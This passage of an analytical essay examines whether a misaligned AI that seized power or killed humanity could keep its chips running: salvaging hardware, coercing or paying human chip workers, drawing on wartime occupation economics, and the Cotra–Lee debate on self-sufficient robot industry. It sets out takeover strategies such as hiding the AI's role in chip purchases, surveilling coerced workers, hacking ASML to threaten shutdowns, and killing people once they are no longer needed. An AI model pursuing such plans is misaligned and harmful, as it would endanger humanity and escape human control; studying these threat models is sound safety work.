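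Servers need frequent maintenance even when the power stays on. *ReviveMoE* reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in its AI systems, and many of the failures required repair by the vendor. These rates cover all hardware failures, not just chip failures. If whole servers failed at these rates and nobody repaired them, between a fifth and almost half would be out of use within a year. That is much higher than the 5% to 15% used for chips alone, but many of the chips in the failed servers would still work.

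An AI with 1.6 million H100s, a tenth of the stock running at the end of 2025, would have about 480 GPU-related failures a day at the Llama failure rate. Technicians could handle that many if they were still alive and willing. Without them, the AI would need robots that could find the right server, open it and replace a part.

How long an AI could last without new chips depends heavily on who is left to maintain the old ones. If the fabs stopped but the rest of the economy kept going, power companies, technicians and makers of ordinary spare parts could keep most of the chips running for years. If everyone died, nearly all data centres would probably stop long before their chips wore out.

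### Living off salvaged hardware

An AI might not need the data centres to survive. Steven Byrnes defended this possibility in 2025 in an exchange with a commenter on his essay about brain-like AI. The commenter argued that many stories of AI takeover assume a superintelligence could do without long supply chains. Microscopic self-copying machines might make that possible, but the commenter expected them to need a year or more of real-world experiments, in which failures would be costly.

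Byrnes replied that an AI would not need such machines. If a takeover brought down the electric grid, the AI could rebuild from as little as one solar-powered chip and one remote-controlled robot, as long as the robot could build other robots and collect more chips and solar panels. In practice, he expected an AI to have many such outposts around the world.

The commenter thought this equipment would break down within weeks or months because it depended on modern industry. Disempowering people would destroy the trade that industry relies on, and the surviving AIs would have few resources and very little compute. The commenter guessed that it would take at least 300 to 3,000 years before the AIs could keep producing robots.

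To find the source of the disagreement, Byrnes proposed a simplified case. Everyone on Earth dies at once, leaving an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on one chip with a solar panel and controls two robots. Each additional chip and panel the robots find can run another copy of the AI, and each robot they build from scavenged parts can help search for more chips and panels. If one robot breaks, another can repair it.

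Byrnes asked what would fail within months. Solar cells can work for 30 years, he wrote, and GPUs reportedly last for decades. The AI would take very good care of chips it could not replace. It could find usable GPUs in houses on every street and, he thought, hundreds of millions more in data centres. He also noted that students had built crude remote-controlled robots for $20,000 that could vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal. He accepted that the AI would need a long time before it could run even a much simpler chip industry than today's, but it would have no deadline, he wrote.

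The commenter answered that power generators would fail within weeks or months, the grid would collapse within days, and the AI would have no electricity after two weeks at most. As evidence, the commenter cited two Reddit threads, one from a forum about surviving zombies. Byrnes replied that he had included the solar panel so that the AI would not need a grid. He admitted that connecting a chip to a panel takes some work, since home solar systems are often wired to shut down when the grid does. But he thought a resourceful engineer could do it with car batteries, wires and the electronics already attached to the panels.

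The commenter had missed that the AI in the example was independent of the grid, and then conceded that such an AI could rebuild supply chains from nothing, though slowly and painfully. The timescale of centuries did not come up again.

### What a salvaging AI could do

Byrnes was right about his own example, but the commenter's point about the grid applies to almost all of the world's compute. An H100-class chip uses about 670 watts at full power, or roughly twice that with its share of a data centre's other equipment. A rooftop solar panel rated at 400 watts might average 70 watts over a day and night, so one chip alone would need about ten panels, which a house could reasonably have. The world's whole stock of chips at the end of 2025 would need around 300 million panels, plus enough batteries for the night and the labour to connect them.

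A salvaging AI with 1,000 powered chips would start with about 1,000 human-equivalent workers, based on Byrnes's guess of about one chip per human equivalent. The full stock of chips would give it 16 million. An AI built like today's language models might not even be able to start, because the largest models don't fit in one chip's memory and have to run on several linked chips.

Chip lifetimes would hardly matter for a population of 1,000 workers. Even if each chip lasted only five years, the workers would use up 200 a year out of a stock of millions. Floods, fires and corrosion would probably destroy the stored chips before the AI used them all. Batteries would wear out sooner than chips or solar panels, but the AI could do without most of them by working only in daylight.

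The robots are the weakest part of Byrnes's case. Their numbers can grow only if each robot builds more than one working replacement before it breaks, and a machine made from old car parts may be clumsier than the one that built it. People also controlled the robots he cites, and could notice and correct problems. An AI as clever as von Neumann might learn to do the same, but with only two robots, it might lose both to accidents before it did.

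The pace of growth matters too. If the number of outposts doubled every year, one would become about 1,000 in ten years and a million in twenty, while plenty of salvageable panels still worked. If it doubled every three years, reaching 1,000 would take thirty years, and by then the original panels would be at the end of the lifespan Byrnes gives them. An AI that started with thousands of outposts would save most of that time.

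Byrnes's example also assumes, for simplicity, that everyone is dead. His argument is therefore about whether an AI could outlive humanity, not whether it could keep control of survivors. Survivors would want the same panels, batteries and tools, and they could smash an outpost with a hammer. A few thousand AI workers scattered across rooftops would be in a much weaker position than the millions that had taken over.

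A less careful AI might not plan for any of this. One reply in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, the forum discussion of the AI Impacts post, compares the danger to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. It describes a successor to ChaosGPT, an AI agent told to destroy humanity, that plays the part of an evil AI without thinking through the consequences. The successor seizes enough computers, communications and power to cause a catastrophe. When it later needs maintenance, it tries to call the people who used to do it, but nobody is left to answer. Another reply argues that an AI competent enough to kill everyone would probably foresee this, but adds that AI systems have so far failed in very inhuman ways.

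## Whether an AI could keep human chip production working for it

If people kept making chips for an AI, it would not have to rely on a shrinking stock. Capturing existing production avoids the supply-chain barrier because a buyer of chips doesn't need to know how to make them. Nvidia owns no fabs, but it receives millions of finished processors a year because it orders and pays for them. An AI could get chips the same way. Much of the difficulty of making chips comes from tacit knowledge, which experienced workers have never written down, and those workers would still be there to use it.

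An AI might not need the chip industry's whole output. If sales grow as expected, buyers will have received 50 to 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, including 30 to 40 million that year. If a tenth of the total failed each year, replacing them would take about a sixth of 2026's production. An AI that only wanted to keep control could therefore manage with a badly run industry, though one that wanted to expand would need far more chips.

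An AI that relied on people to make its chips would need companies throughout the supply chain to keep delivering, whether their workers trusted it, wanted its money or feared it. Making a chip can take more than a thousand steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), and a shortage of one input can halt production far downstream. Shin-Etsu and SUMCO of Japan are major suppliers of silicon wafers. Japanese firms also make many of the photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that fabs use to print circuits, while Linde, Air Liquide and Air Products supply high-purity gases.

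### Working for an AI that people trust

A misaligned AI could most easily keep chip production going if people trusted it, because nobody in the chip industry would have to change anything. Chip workers already make hardware for AI systems without checking what those systems will do. Workers across the supply chain, in every country, could withhold everything the AI needs, but they would keep cooperating because they would see no reason to stop.

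People could also lose control gradually, even if no AI ever plotted against them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to workers. If AI replaced most workers, they would earn less, and companies would have less reason to make what those workers want.

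A government that lived on taxes from AI profits would also depend less on educated and productive citizens, much as some oil-rich states do now. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Automated forces would remove that check. Kulveit and colleagues expect these changes to reinforce one another. For example, a government that handed out AI wealth to the unemployed would gain power over people who were losing their economic leverage.

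Most economic activity might eventually go into AI operations, including "building vast computing infrastructure". The chip stock would then keep growing without any AI seizing a fab. This would be a takeover if AI systems ended up making the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues think AI systems could gain a great deal of power this way, and that people might never get it back.

Chip workers are a partial exception to this account. Kulveit and colleagues expect strikes to lose their force because employers could replace strikers with AI, but employers couldn't do this for jobs that AI can't do. If fabs still needed people, process engineers would have bargaining power long after programmers and accountants had lost theirs. Oil-rich governments often use their wealth to keep elites and the army loyal. An AI running the economy could buy chip engineers' loyalty in the same way while neglecting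 nearly everyone else.

Those engineers might still have little say over what their work was for. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that before people compete with independent AI agents, they will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. A fab engineer in such a team might keep adjusting the machines but rely on an AI to decide which chips to make and who should get them.

dnhkng argues that neglecting everyone else could also break the supply chain. A company that makes photoresists may also serve makers of cars, consumer electronics and medical devices. If mass unemployment destroyed those markets, orders for AI chips alone might not keep its factory open, and qualifying a replacement supplier would take years. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. An economy in which most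 people had lost their incomes might not sustain that progress.

But a buyer that can't do without a chemical can pay more for it, or buy the factory. dnhkng doubts that rival technology companies would do this for a whole industry, because each would leave the others to pay. A single AI that directed all of their spending would not have that problem, but it would still have to notice which obscure suppliers were about to fail and save them in time.

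People might also stop trusting the AI. So few fabs now make advanced chips that governments could realistically track and control production. If they stopped trusting the AI while they still had that power, they could quickly cut off its supply. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists dependence on AI and public support for it among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain it.

### Paying and persuading

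AI Impacts doubts that an AI could persuade everyone with the relevant skills, but an AI with money would not have to. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people in rich countries can reliably buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas, mostly acting out of self-interest, have built a system that supplies it. Coffee buyers don't have to persuade any of these people, and chip orders work the same way. An AI might need the cooperation of only a few dozen people, such as executives at a cloud company or the owners of a front company, while everyone else did their ordinary jobs.

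Cotra suggests that AIs could manipulate or coerce some people into building infrastructure for them, perhaps in secret. Secrecy would matter if the AI were considered dangerous, because companies can turn away particular customers and governments can restrict exports (*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, 2026). The Netherlands already bars ASML from selling its EUV machines to China. An AI that paid for chips would have to hide its role or ensure that the few companies and governments able to stop the sale didn't want to.

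After an open takeover, an AI that relied on wages to keep people making chips would also have to keep money worth earning. A lithography engineer works for wages because they pay for food, housing and a child's schooling, so the AI would need to preserve farms, banks, courts and much of the rest of ordinary life, at least in the countries that made its chips.

Workers the AI needed might expect good terms. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a bargaining model to show that they might not get them. In the model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources. The AI is fully productive only if people get at least a share x̄, which sustains their labour and institutions. Otherwise, it produces only a fraction θ as much from the same resources. People need a share x_h to be as well off as they were before AI. If the AI doesn't care about people,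 a division that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other exists only if:

θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

Suppose AI doubles the productivity of the resources people hold, so x_h in Mohseni's model is one half. Suppose also that a fifth of all resources is enough to keep people working, so x̄ is 0.2. A division that benefits both sides is then possible as long as θ is below one half.

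But an AI with nearly all the bargaining power could offer people only the fifth they need to keep working. They would be about half as well off as before AI, by Mohseni's measure of human welfare, but they would accept if refusing would leave them even worse off. Chip production could then continue by peaceful agreement.

Mohseni also draws on an idea from the theory of conflict, that a side growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms. If engineers saw robots learning their jobs, they would have little reason to believe good pay would last. They might do better to strike while the AI still needed them.

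### People with cameras and earpieces

Coercion gets harder as the number of people increases, and Cotra and Lee disagreed widely about how many an AI would need. Cotra described a thousand people sustaining an AI population by doing unskilled physical work. They would wear head-mounted cameras and hear the AI's instructions through earpieces, so they would not need the expertise of today's fab workers.

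Lee agreed that such a society could be possible a decade or more before robots could affordably do everything people do. But he thought it would take tens of millions of people. If a thousand bodies were enough, he said, an AI could use humanoid robots, even if they broke down every week and it had to keep repairing them.

Cotra then explained that she meant thousands of people working alongside millions of robots, in factories much more automated than today's. Lee still disagreed, because people also work in mines and forests, climb telephone poles and crawl through narrow spaces to connect cables. He argued that even if robots did 99% of a job, someone would have to be nearby for the rest, and a person in Taiwan couldn't help at a mine in Chile. He said the number of people needed could be millions, or tens or hundreds of millions.

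Lee's point about geography is good, but it doesn't necessarily lead to tens of millions of people. Suppose an AI economy had 100,000 mines, factories, power stations and other sites that each needed one person on duty at all times. With 40-hour weeks, that would take about 420,000 people, far more than Cotra's thousands and far fewer than Lee's first estimate. The total depends on the number of sites and how often the robots need help, and neither Cotra nor Lee had figures for those.

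Directing workers through earpieces would also work better for some jobs than others. An AI could guide a newcomer through replacing a cable because it would know how to do the job itself, but it could not guide one through fixing a fault in a fab that only an experienced engineer knew how to fix. The workers it could direct most easily would therefore be the easiest for it to replace, and it would still need the willing help of many experts.

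Lee said he hoped people would not put up with taking orders in this way. History suggests that many people would, at least for a few years.

### What occupiers got from industrial economies

*Does Conquest Pay?* (Liberman, 1996) examines what conquerors gained from industrial societies in the twentieth century. Its cases are Germany's occupations in the two world wars, the Allied occupation of Germany's Ruhr region in 1923, the Japanese empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. Liberman concluded that ruthless invaders could profit from conquest by suppressing opposition and forcing people to collaborate. He estimated that a conquered economy was worth at least half as much to its ruler as the economy of a committed ally.

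Liberman found that modern economies were easier to exploit than poor ones. They have more to take, and the technology that helps their people organise also helps a ruler watch them. Few of their workers grow their own food, so a conqueror can make them choose between working and starving. But the conqueror has to be ruthless and hold the territory long enough to benefit. Germany gained little from Belgium in the First World War, and the occupiers of the Ruhr gained little at first. Liberman blamed both failures on a lack of ruthlessness.

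The largest gains came in the Second World War. According to Scherner and White's *Paying for Hitler's War*, France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany, while Denmark delivered only about a tenth. By 1943, half of the French workforce worked for the German war effort. Payments from other countries covered a quarter to a third of Germany's war costs.

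Occupied France paid Germany 400 million francs a day at first and 500 million by 1943, according to *Currying Maximum Favor* (The Wilson Quarterly, 2008). Germany also took 92% of the country's oil and conscripted 649,000 French civilians to work in German factories. The article cites the economists Filippo Occhino, Kim Oosterlinck and Eugene White, who concluded that an occupier probably could not take more than this without dismantling the state it had conquered.

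Germany could rely on French people to help run occupied France. White's *The Long Shadow of Vichy* attributes the steady flow of resources to collaboration by the remaining French elite and passive acceptance by most of the population. Elsewhere in occupied Europe, Dutch industry boomed in the first years of the occupation, and Danish companies made good profits. An AI could likewise leave managers and officials in their jobs and let them deal with the workers.

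The Germans never had complete control, however, and Dutch farmers hid about 20% to 25% of their production. An AI could still replace its chips after losses on that scale, since a third of current chip output would be about twice what it needed to do so.

*The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (Brooks 1999) gives several reasons not to generalise from Liberman's cases. One is that countries whose people resist fiercely are harder to conquer, so the cases may mostly involve countries that were easy to rule. France's behaviour after its defeat in 1940 is weak evidence of how Britain would have behaved under occupation. An AI would have to secure whichever countries made the parts it needed, including any that were hard to rule.

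Brooks also doubts that Eastern Europe was profitable for the Soviet Union. A 1988 report put Soviet subsidies to its allies there at $17 billion a year. This objection matters less for an AI, which would want chips and could afford to lose money on an occupied country if the fabs kept running. The Soviet Union held Eastern Europe for more than forty years, longer than most people on either side of the chip dispute expect an AI to need human workers.

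The spread of modern industry across countries is a more serious problem. Brooks points out that a conqueror could once capture nearly everything needed to build a car by invading one country. Today the engine, body panels and transmission may come from three different countries. Advanced chip production is an extreme case of this.

### Taking a fab by force

In August 2022, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told CNN that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would leave the company's fabs unable to operate. "Nobody can control TSMC by force," he said. According to DatacenterDynamics, he meant that the fabs depend on constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts and engineering software, as well as on staff willing to work.

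Liu had a reason to exaggerate the danger. According to the Taipei Times (2022), he also said that losing TSMC's chips would cause economic turmoil in China, and that this would make people "think twice". But his explanation is plausible, and the machines are another reason to believe it.

In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that ASML could remotely shut down the EUV machines it had sold to TSMC, and that it had assured Dutch officials it could do so if China invaded Taiwan. The claims came from anonymous sources, and both companies declined to comment. The sources also said the machines need so much upkeep that they would soon stop working without ASML's spare parts. TSMC's staff do some routine maintenance but can't make those parts, so ASML could also stop the machines more slowly by ending deliveries.

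Both accounts concern a country that seizes Taiwan while suppliers elsewhere remain outside its control. They are strong evidence that an AI could not keep TSMC producing chips by capturing Taiwan alone. They are weaker evidence about an AI that also controlled the suppliers, or that had taken power without interrupting trade. An AI that broke into ASML's systems could threaten to shut down TSMC's machines remotely, though doing so would cut off the AI's own supply of chips.

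Controlling every supplier by force would be extremely demanding, because a chip made without one essential chemical is useless. By contrast, when Dutch farmers hid a quarter of their food, Germany could still take some of the rest. Suppose making a chip requires 500 chemicals, and coercion keeps each one arriving 99% of the time. If the failures are independent, all 500 will be available less than 1% of the time. With 99.9% reliability for each chemical, that rises to about 61%.

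Real supply chains are more robust than this because companies keep stocks and can sometimes find substitutes. But the calculation shows why coercion that would keep a coal mine running might not work for a fab.

### What an AI could do that human occupiers couldn't

An AI could watch the people working for it much more closely than any occupying army could. With a tenth of the chips that were running at the end of 2025, it could have about 23 million human-equivalent AI workers. It could assign one to supervise each of 10 million people and still have more than half left for other work. But following hours of video might take ten times as much compute per supervisor. The AI could then closely watch only about 2.3 million people, even if it used all of these chips for supervision.

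An AI could watch chip workers without understanding their work. Brooks argues that a supervisor can easily measure simple physical labour but may not be able to tell whether an expert is avoiding work or thinking about a difficult problem. dnhkng makes a similar point about chip engineers, who may sense that something is wrong with a production run without being able to explain why, so even complete surveillance would not reveal their reasoning.

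An AI might learn to recognise bad decisions by comparing thousands of engineers and the results of their work. But it would need engineers less as it got better at judging what they should have done, so its supervision would be weakest in the jobs where it depended most on people.

Brooks also expects close supervision to discourage innovation, and investors to avoid a conquered country. Both problems would matter less to an AI than to a human ruler, because the AI could do much of the research itself and would gain a lot even if fabs only kept making the same chips. Brooks notes that skilled workers are often the people best able to leave a conquered country, but they might have nowhere to go if an AI controlled many countries.

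In other ways, an AI would be in a weaker position than Germany was. Germany had its own factories, workers and soldiers, and it still paid most of its war costs itself. An AI would have chips and software but no home country. It would depend on Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, the United States and many others, and a revolt in one of them could stop production in all of them.

The AI would also need someone to carry out its threats. It could use cameras to identify engineers who refused to work, but until robots could arrest them, it would have to rely on human police and soldiers, who might refuse as well. It could cut off wages or food rations without using force, but only if the people who ran the banks and shops cooperated. Coercion would therefore work best through governments that already had obedient security forces, and few of the countries that matter most to chipmaking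 are police states.

### Strikes, sabotage and the collapse of trade

A strike in the fabs would hurt an AI slowly, because chips already in data centres would keep running. If a tenth of them failed each year, the AI would lose about a tenth of its chips during a year-long strike that stopped all production. Few workers could go that long without pay, so the AI could probably outlast them.

Power workers and data-centre technicians could do much more damage, because a blackout can stop the chips within hours. But cutting the power would also harm hospitals and households, including many of the strikers' own families. These workers might also be easier for the AI to replace than experienced process engineers.

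Workers could sabotage production just by being slightly careless. If each of a thousand production steps ruined one chip in 10,000, about 90% of the chips would survive the whole process. If carelessness raised that rate to one in 1,000, only about 37% would survive, though no single worker would have done anything obviously wrong. The AI would still get more than the sixth of current output it needed to replace its losses, but it would have trouble expanding. Open sabotage of the EUV machines could stop production entirely.

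The collapse of trade could be a bigger problem than resistance, because it could happen even if nobody resisted. War could close ports, and a pandemic could kill the only people who knew how to make a particular part. Even companies the AI had not attacked might stop relying on factories in territory it controlled. Brooks expects this to happen after an ordinary conquest, because buyers fear further fighting, confiscation and sanctions. An AI could therefore destroy the industry it was trying to capture if it took power violently, but might keep it in working order if it did so quietly.

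If an important supplier disappeared, the AI would have the choices that Brooks describes for any conqueror. It could build a new factory, convert an existing one, or buy the part elsewhere. If only one company had made the part, the AI could not buy it elsewhere, and building or converting a factory could take years. The AI could run on its existing chips for some of that time. If rebuilding took five years and a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, about 59% would still work at the end, provided that people kept the power on and repaired the servers.

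## What an AI would need to make its own chips without people

An AI that depended on captured factories would remain exposed to strikes, sabotage and the collapse of trade. To avoid these risks, it would need an industry that could run without people. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The definition includes the chips, factories, power plants and robots the AIs would rely on.

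An AI could therefore have all the necessary skills and still not be self-sufficient. If people were still building and repairing the power stations when they all died, the AI might not get enough robots working in time to save the grid. Cotra expects AI to take over such work soon after it becomes able to, because she thinks AI companies, fabs and equipment makers would race to automate. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical obstacles would delay them by more than a couple of years.

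### The work people do now

The AI's most urgent job would be to keep the power on. Just to keep its existing chips running, it would need robots to run and repair power stations, transmission lines and cooling systems, maintain the buildings that house the chips, and replace failed server parts.

To make more chips, the AIs in Cotra's scenario would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and use lithography machines to put circuits on them. They would also need buildings to put the chips in and new power stations to run them. Since robots would do all this work, the AIs would need robot factories too, and those would need metals, motors, sensors and more chips.

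*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a self-sufficient economy in which AI and dextrous robots extract materials, make parts, build factories and power plants, and produce the chips used to train the AI that controls the robots. Because each industry supplies another, a gap in one could stop them all.

Cotra expects that as their industry grew, the AIs would run short of certain materials and power sources, and would have to deal with heat and pollution from their own factories. They might also need protection against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which are disturbances from the Sun that can damage power grids. She thinks solving these problems would eventually require science and technology far beyond what people have today.

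### Killing the workforce first

Because of this dependence, AI Impacts argues that killing everyone would be suicide for an AI unless it had first tested its ability to replace them, and that people would probably notice the testing. Robots with hands as good as a person's would reduce the need for testing but not remove it, because most people have such hands and still couldn't run a fab without learning how. People might even ask an AI to prove that it could recreate itself, for instance by designing self-copying spacecraft, though AI Impacts calls such a request obviously dangerous.

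Companies may give an AI much of the practice it needs, which weakens the point about testing. An AI that ran a fab for its owner would learn to make chips openly, with its managers' approval. If other companies then gave it a gas plant and a mine to run, together they would be making the request that AI Impacts considers dangerous, though each step would look like an ordinary way to cut costs. A test of the whole supply chain would still be conspicuous, because no company has a reason to remove people from every stage at once. The AI might therefore know that each stage could run without people, but not whether all the stages would keep running together.

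RAND, an American research organisation, examined extinction more directly. The Sociable quotes from its May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which considers whether an AI could kill everyone with nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer lists the four things an AI would need:

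- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical factories;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to carry on without people to support it.

The RAND team concluded that the attempt would fail if the AI lacked any one of these. The AI would have to outlast human society because its first attack would probably leave survivors. Vermeer notes that a pathogen killing 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. The AI would then have to reach isolated communities after the power workers and repair crews were gone.

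RAND's last requirement is easier to meet than Cotra's definition. An AI that only had to outlast the survivors could do so with the chips it already had, if it could power and repair them for long enough. It would need a chip industry only to keep running for decades afterwards or to grow.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI would not need to hurry, because once people had lost control they would probably not get it back. The AI could seize control, have people build an automated industry, and kill them only when it no longer needed them. AI Impacts's argument doesn't rule out that sequence.

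### Ten years or fifty

Cotra and Lee disagree sharply about how long an AI would have to wait to become self-sufficient. In their debate, which the magazine Asterisk published in June 2026, Cotra said she thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and she wrote in January that it might come within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance that it will never happen.

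Lee has reported on robots for years and has seen them take longer than expected to arrive. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see small wheeled robots that delivered lunch. They worked well and seemed likely to be everywhere soon. Starship, which makes them, has grown a great deal since then, but the robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that they needed more engineering and human maintenance than they seemed to, and that the profits were small. Similarly, Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long it would take to handle nearly all the rest.

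Cotra thinks humanoid robots have been limited more by their AI than by their hardware. If so, better AI could make existing designs useful without any hardware breakthrough. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* offers some support for this. It reports that human-controlled surgical robots can be gentler and more precise than human hands, and that one can peel a quail egg without damaging the membrane inside. So the hardware for delicate work exists. But a surgical robot works in one place, in a clean room with expert staff nearby, and a robot that had to maintain a mine would need to be much tougher.

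Lee thinks robots' bodies are inadequate too. The human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers can't collect the data to train a robot because they don't yet have sensors that can record what a hand feels. Others reply that robots could use different sensors, as some self-driving cars use lasers to make up for the limits of cameras.

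Factory trials in 2026 fit both views. People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that robots from Aitu, a Chinese sewing technology company, separated pieces of soft fabric with a 97% success rate. That is impressive for a task that depends on touch, but the result covers only one product category and one type of fabric. At that rate, a robot handling 1,000 pieces a day would fail about 30 times. Humanoids are also entering car factories, though experts quoted in The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026) doubt that they will improve efficiency as much as supporters claim.

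### How many robots, and how long they last

A robot with good hands would be of little use to an AI if it soon broke down. Lee gives the example of a robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out. He compares this with the human body, which can work for decades. The effect on the number of robots is simple to calculate. If factories make P robots a year and each lasts L years, the fleet eventually settles at

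F = P × L

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) give a range of values for P. They estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production had been doubling every six months. They don't trust that trend, because most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing, not useful work.

They then suppose that robots become so useful at the end of 2027 that demand is nearly unlimited. They think companies could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. The main shortage would be of precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. Existing supply would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. But reducers are much easier to make than chips, because they don't require clean rooms and their tolerances are in micrometres, not nanometres.

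The table shows the fleets that two of these production rates could eventually support if nobody repaired the robots.

| Working life | Fleet at 3 million robots a year | Fleet at 10 million robots a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 58,000 | 190,000 |
| 1 year | 3 million | 10 million |
| 5 years | 15 million | 50 million |

Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies. Factories could supply that many soon after 2030 if the robots lasted a year or more, but not if they lasted only a week. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. Denain and Rivière's figures allow for a faster buildup. If production reached 5 to 10 million robots in 2030 and then doubled every year, factories would have made 100 million by 2033 or 2034. That schedule depends on robots becoming good enough by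 the end of 2027, but Lee thinks this will take much longer.

Robots that break often could still be useful if they could repair each other. Suppose each robot broke after a week and another robot needed a full day to fix it. In every eight days, a robot would spend one day broken, one day repairing another robot and six doing other work, so the fleet would lose only a quarter of its time. An AI with no people left might find such robots good enough, as long as it could make the spare parts, even though no company would buy them if people could do the job more cheaply.

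This partly explains why the forecasts are so far apart. Lee asks when robots will do everything people do at a reasonable cost, because companies won't replace their workers until then. He expects companies to buy specialised machines that do 95% to 99% of a job and to hire a person for the rest. A robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and tougher than one that walks, and a person can carry parts to it. Such factories could be extremely productive and still leave an AI helpless without people. Lee would therefore take a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots as a sign that he was wrong, even if their hands were poor.

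Collier also noted that chipmakers have good reason to train AI on their own processes, but a company that makes one obscure component may not. Cotra answers that general-purpose robots will do the work at such companies. She compares them to language models, which learned to write essays, answer history questions and write code at around the same time because developers trained them on a very broad range of text. Robots might learn mining, construction and repairs together in the same way. But developers could train language models on the internet, and nobody has an equally large record of people doing manual work.

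### Know-how inside the fabs

Even with perfect robots, an AI would need to know how to make chips. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but their machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem, and much of this has never been written down.

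Cotra replies that AI companies might already have trained their systems on this tacit knowledge, since automating the work would be profitable, or that the AIs might be intelligent enough to rediscover it. They could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Her first reply depends on who disappears and when. AI would lack the engineers' knowledge if they all vanished tomorrow, but it might have most of it if they vanished after ten years of working alongside AI systems that recorded every adjustment. Her second reply works even if nobody trained the AI on the job, but experiments take time. A chip takes about 16 weeks to make, so an AI that had to wait for finished chips to learn from each attempt could make only about three attempts a year on any one production line. Running many lines at once and testing wafers partway through would help a great deal,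 but the AI would be using up chemicals and spare parts that it might not yet know how to make.

Lee also questioned how much money automation would save beyond workers' salaries, since he doubted that it would make a fab much faster. He assumed that fabs had already automated most routine work and kept people mainly to fix machines. Collier pointed out that the United States has struggled to find trained workers for new fabs. Cotra added that TSMC was not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expected for AI chips, so companies would want to automate in order to build more fabs, not just to speed up existing ones. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable, but suspected that companies lacked the expertise to build them.

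Samsung has since provided evidence about the incentive. *삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다* (이, 2026), a November article in South Korea's Electronic Times, reports that the company has set up a robotics team for its chip factories. Samsung plans to choose partners by the end of 2026, test their technology in 2027 and start using robots in 2028. It has already automated most of the movement of wafers, but people still maintain the equipment, supply parts and look after the buildings. Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance* that the first target will probably be preventive maintenance, which is close to the work Lee expected would keep people in fabs.

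*Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage* (Saleem, 2026) connects Samsung's plan to a costly dispute over bonuses, a motive that didn't come up in the debate. If Samsung succeeds, its workers will no longer be able to stop production by striking, either against the company or against a misaligned AI.

The company is also collecting some of the knowledge that Lee thought AI might lack. According to TechNews' *不再讓工會罷工掐脖子，三星攜手夥伴發展無人晶圓廠架構* (2026), it has built a platform that shares production data with its equipment and parts suppliers in real time, and hopes to develop it into an AI system that runs factories. Such data could teach an AI which settings lead to which faults, but would not include anything that an engineer noticed and never recorded.

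These plans are a long way from a fab without people. With a 2030 target, Samsung would have only about two years after the first robots arrive to meet it. Chen (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*, describes work on shared charging standards for fab robots as groundwork for unmanned manufacturing, but EconoTimes reports in *Working-Level Staff at Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Discuss Shared Fab Robot* (2026) that the talks have produced no approved specification or schedule. Even a fully automated Samsung fab would rely on people at ASML, chemical plants and mines. The news supports Cotra's claim that chipmakers want to automate, but gives little evidence about whether they can do so by 2036.

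### A simpler chip industry

An AI might not have to copy today's chip industry. In his exchange about salvaged hardware, Byrnes argued that people have optimised chip production for cost, not simplicity. An AI starting again could use electron-beam lithography, which draws a circuit directly on the wafer. Byrnes says these machines can print finer details than EUV machines and are vastly easier to build. They are also extremely slow, so he imagines millions of them in warehouses covering square kilometres.

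A rough calculation shows why he needs so many. The time to draw one layer of a circuit is

t = D × A / I

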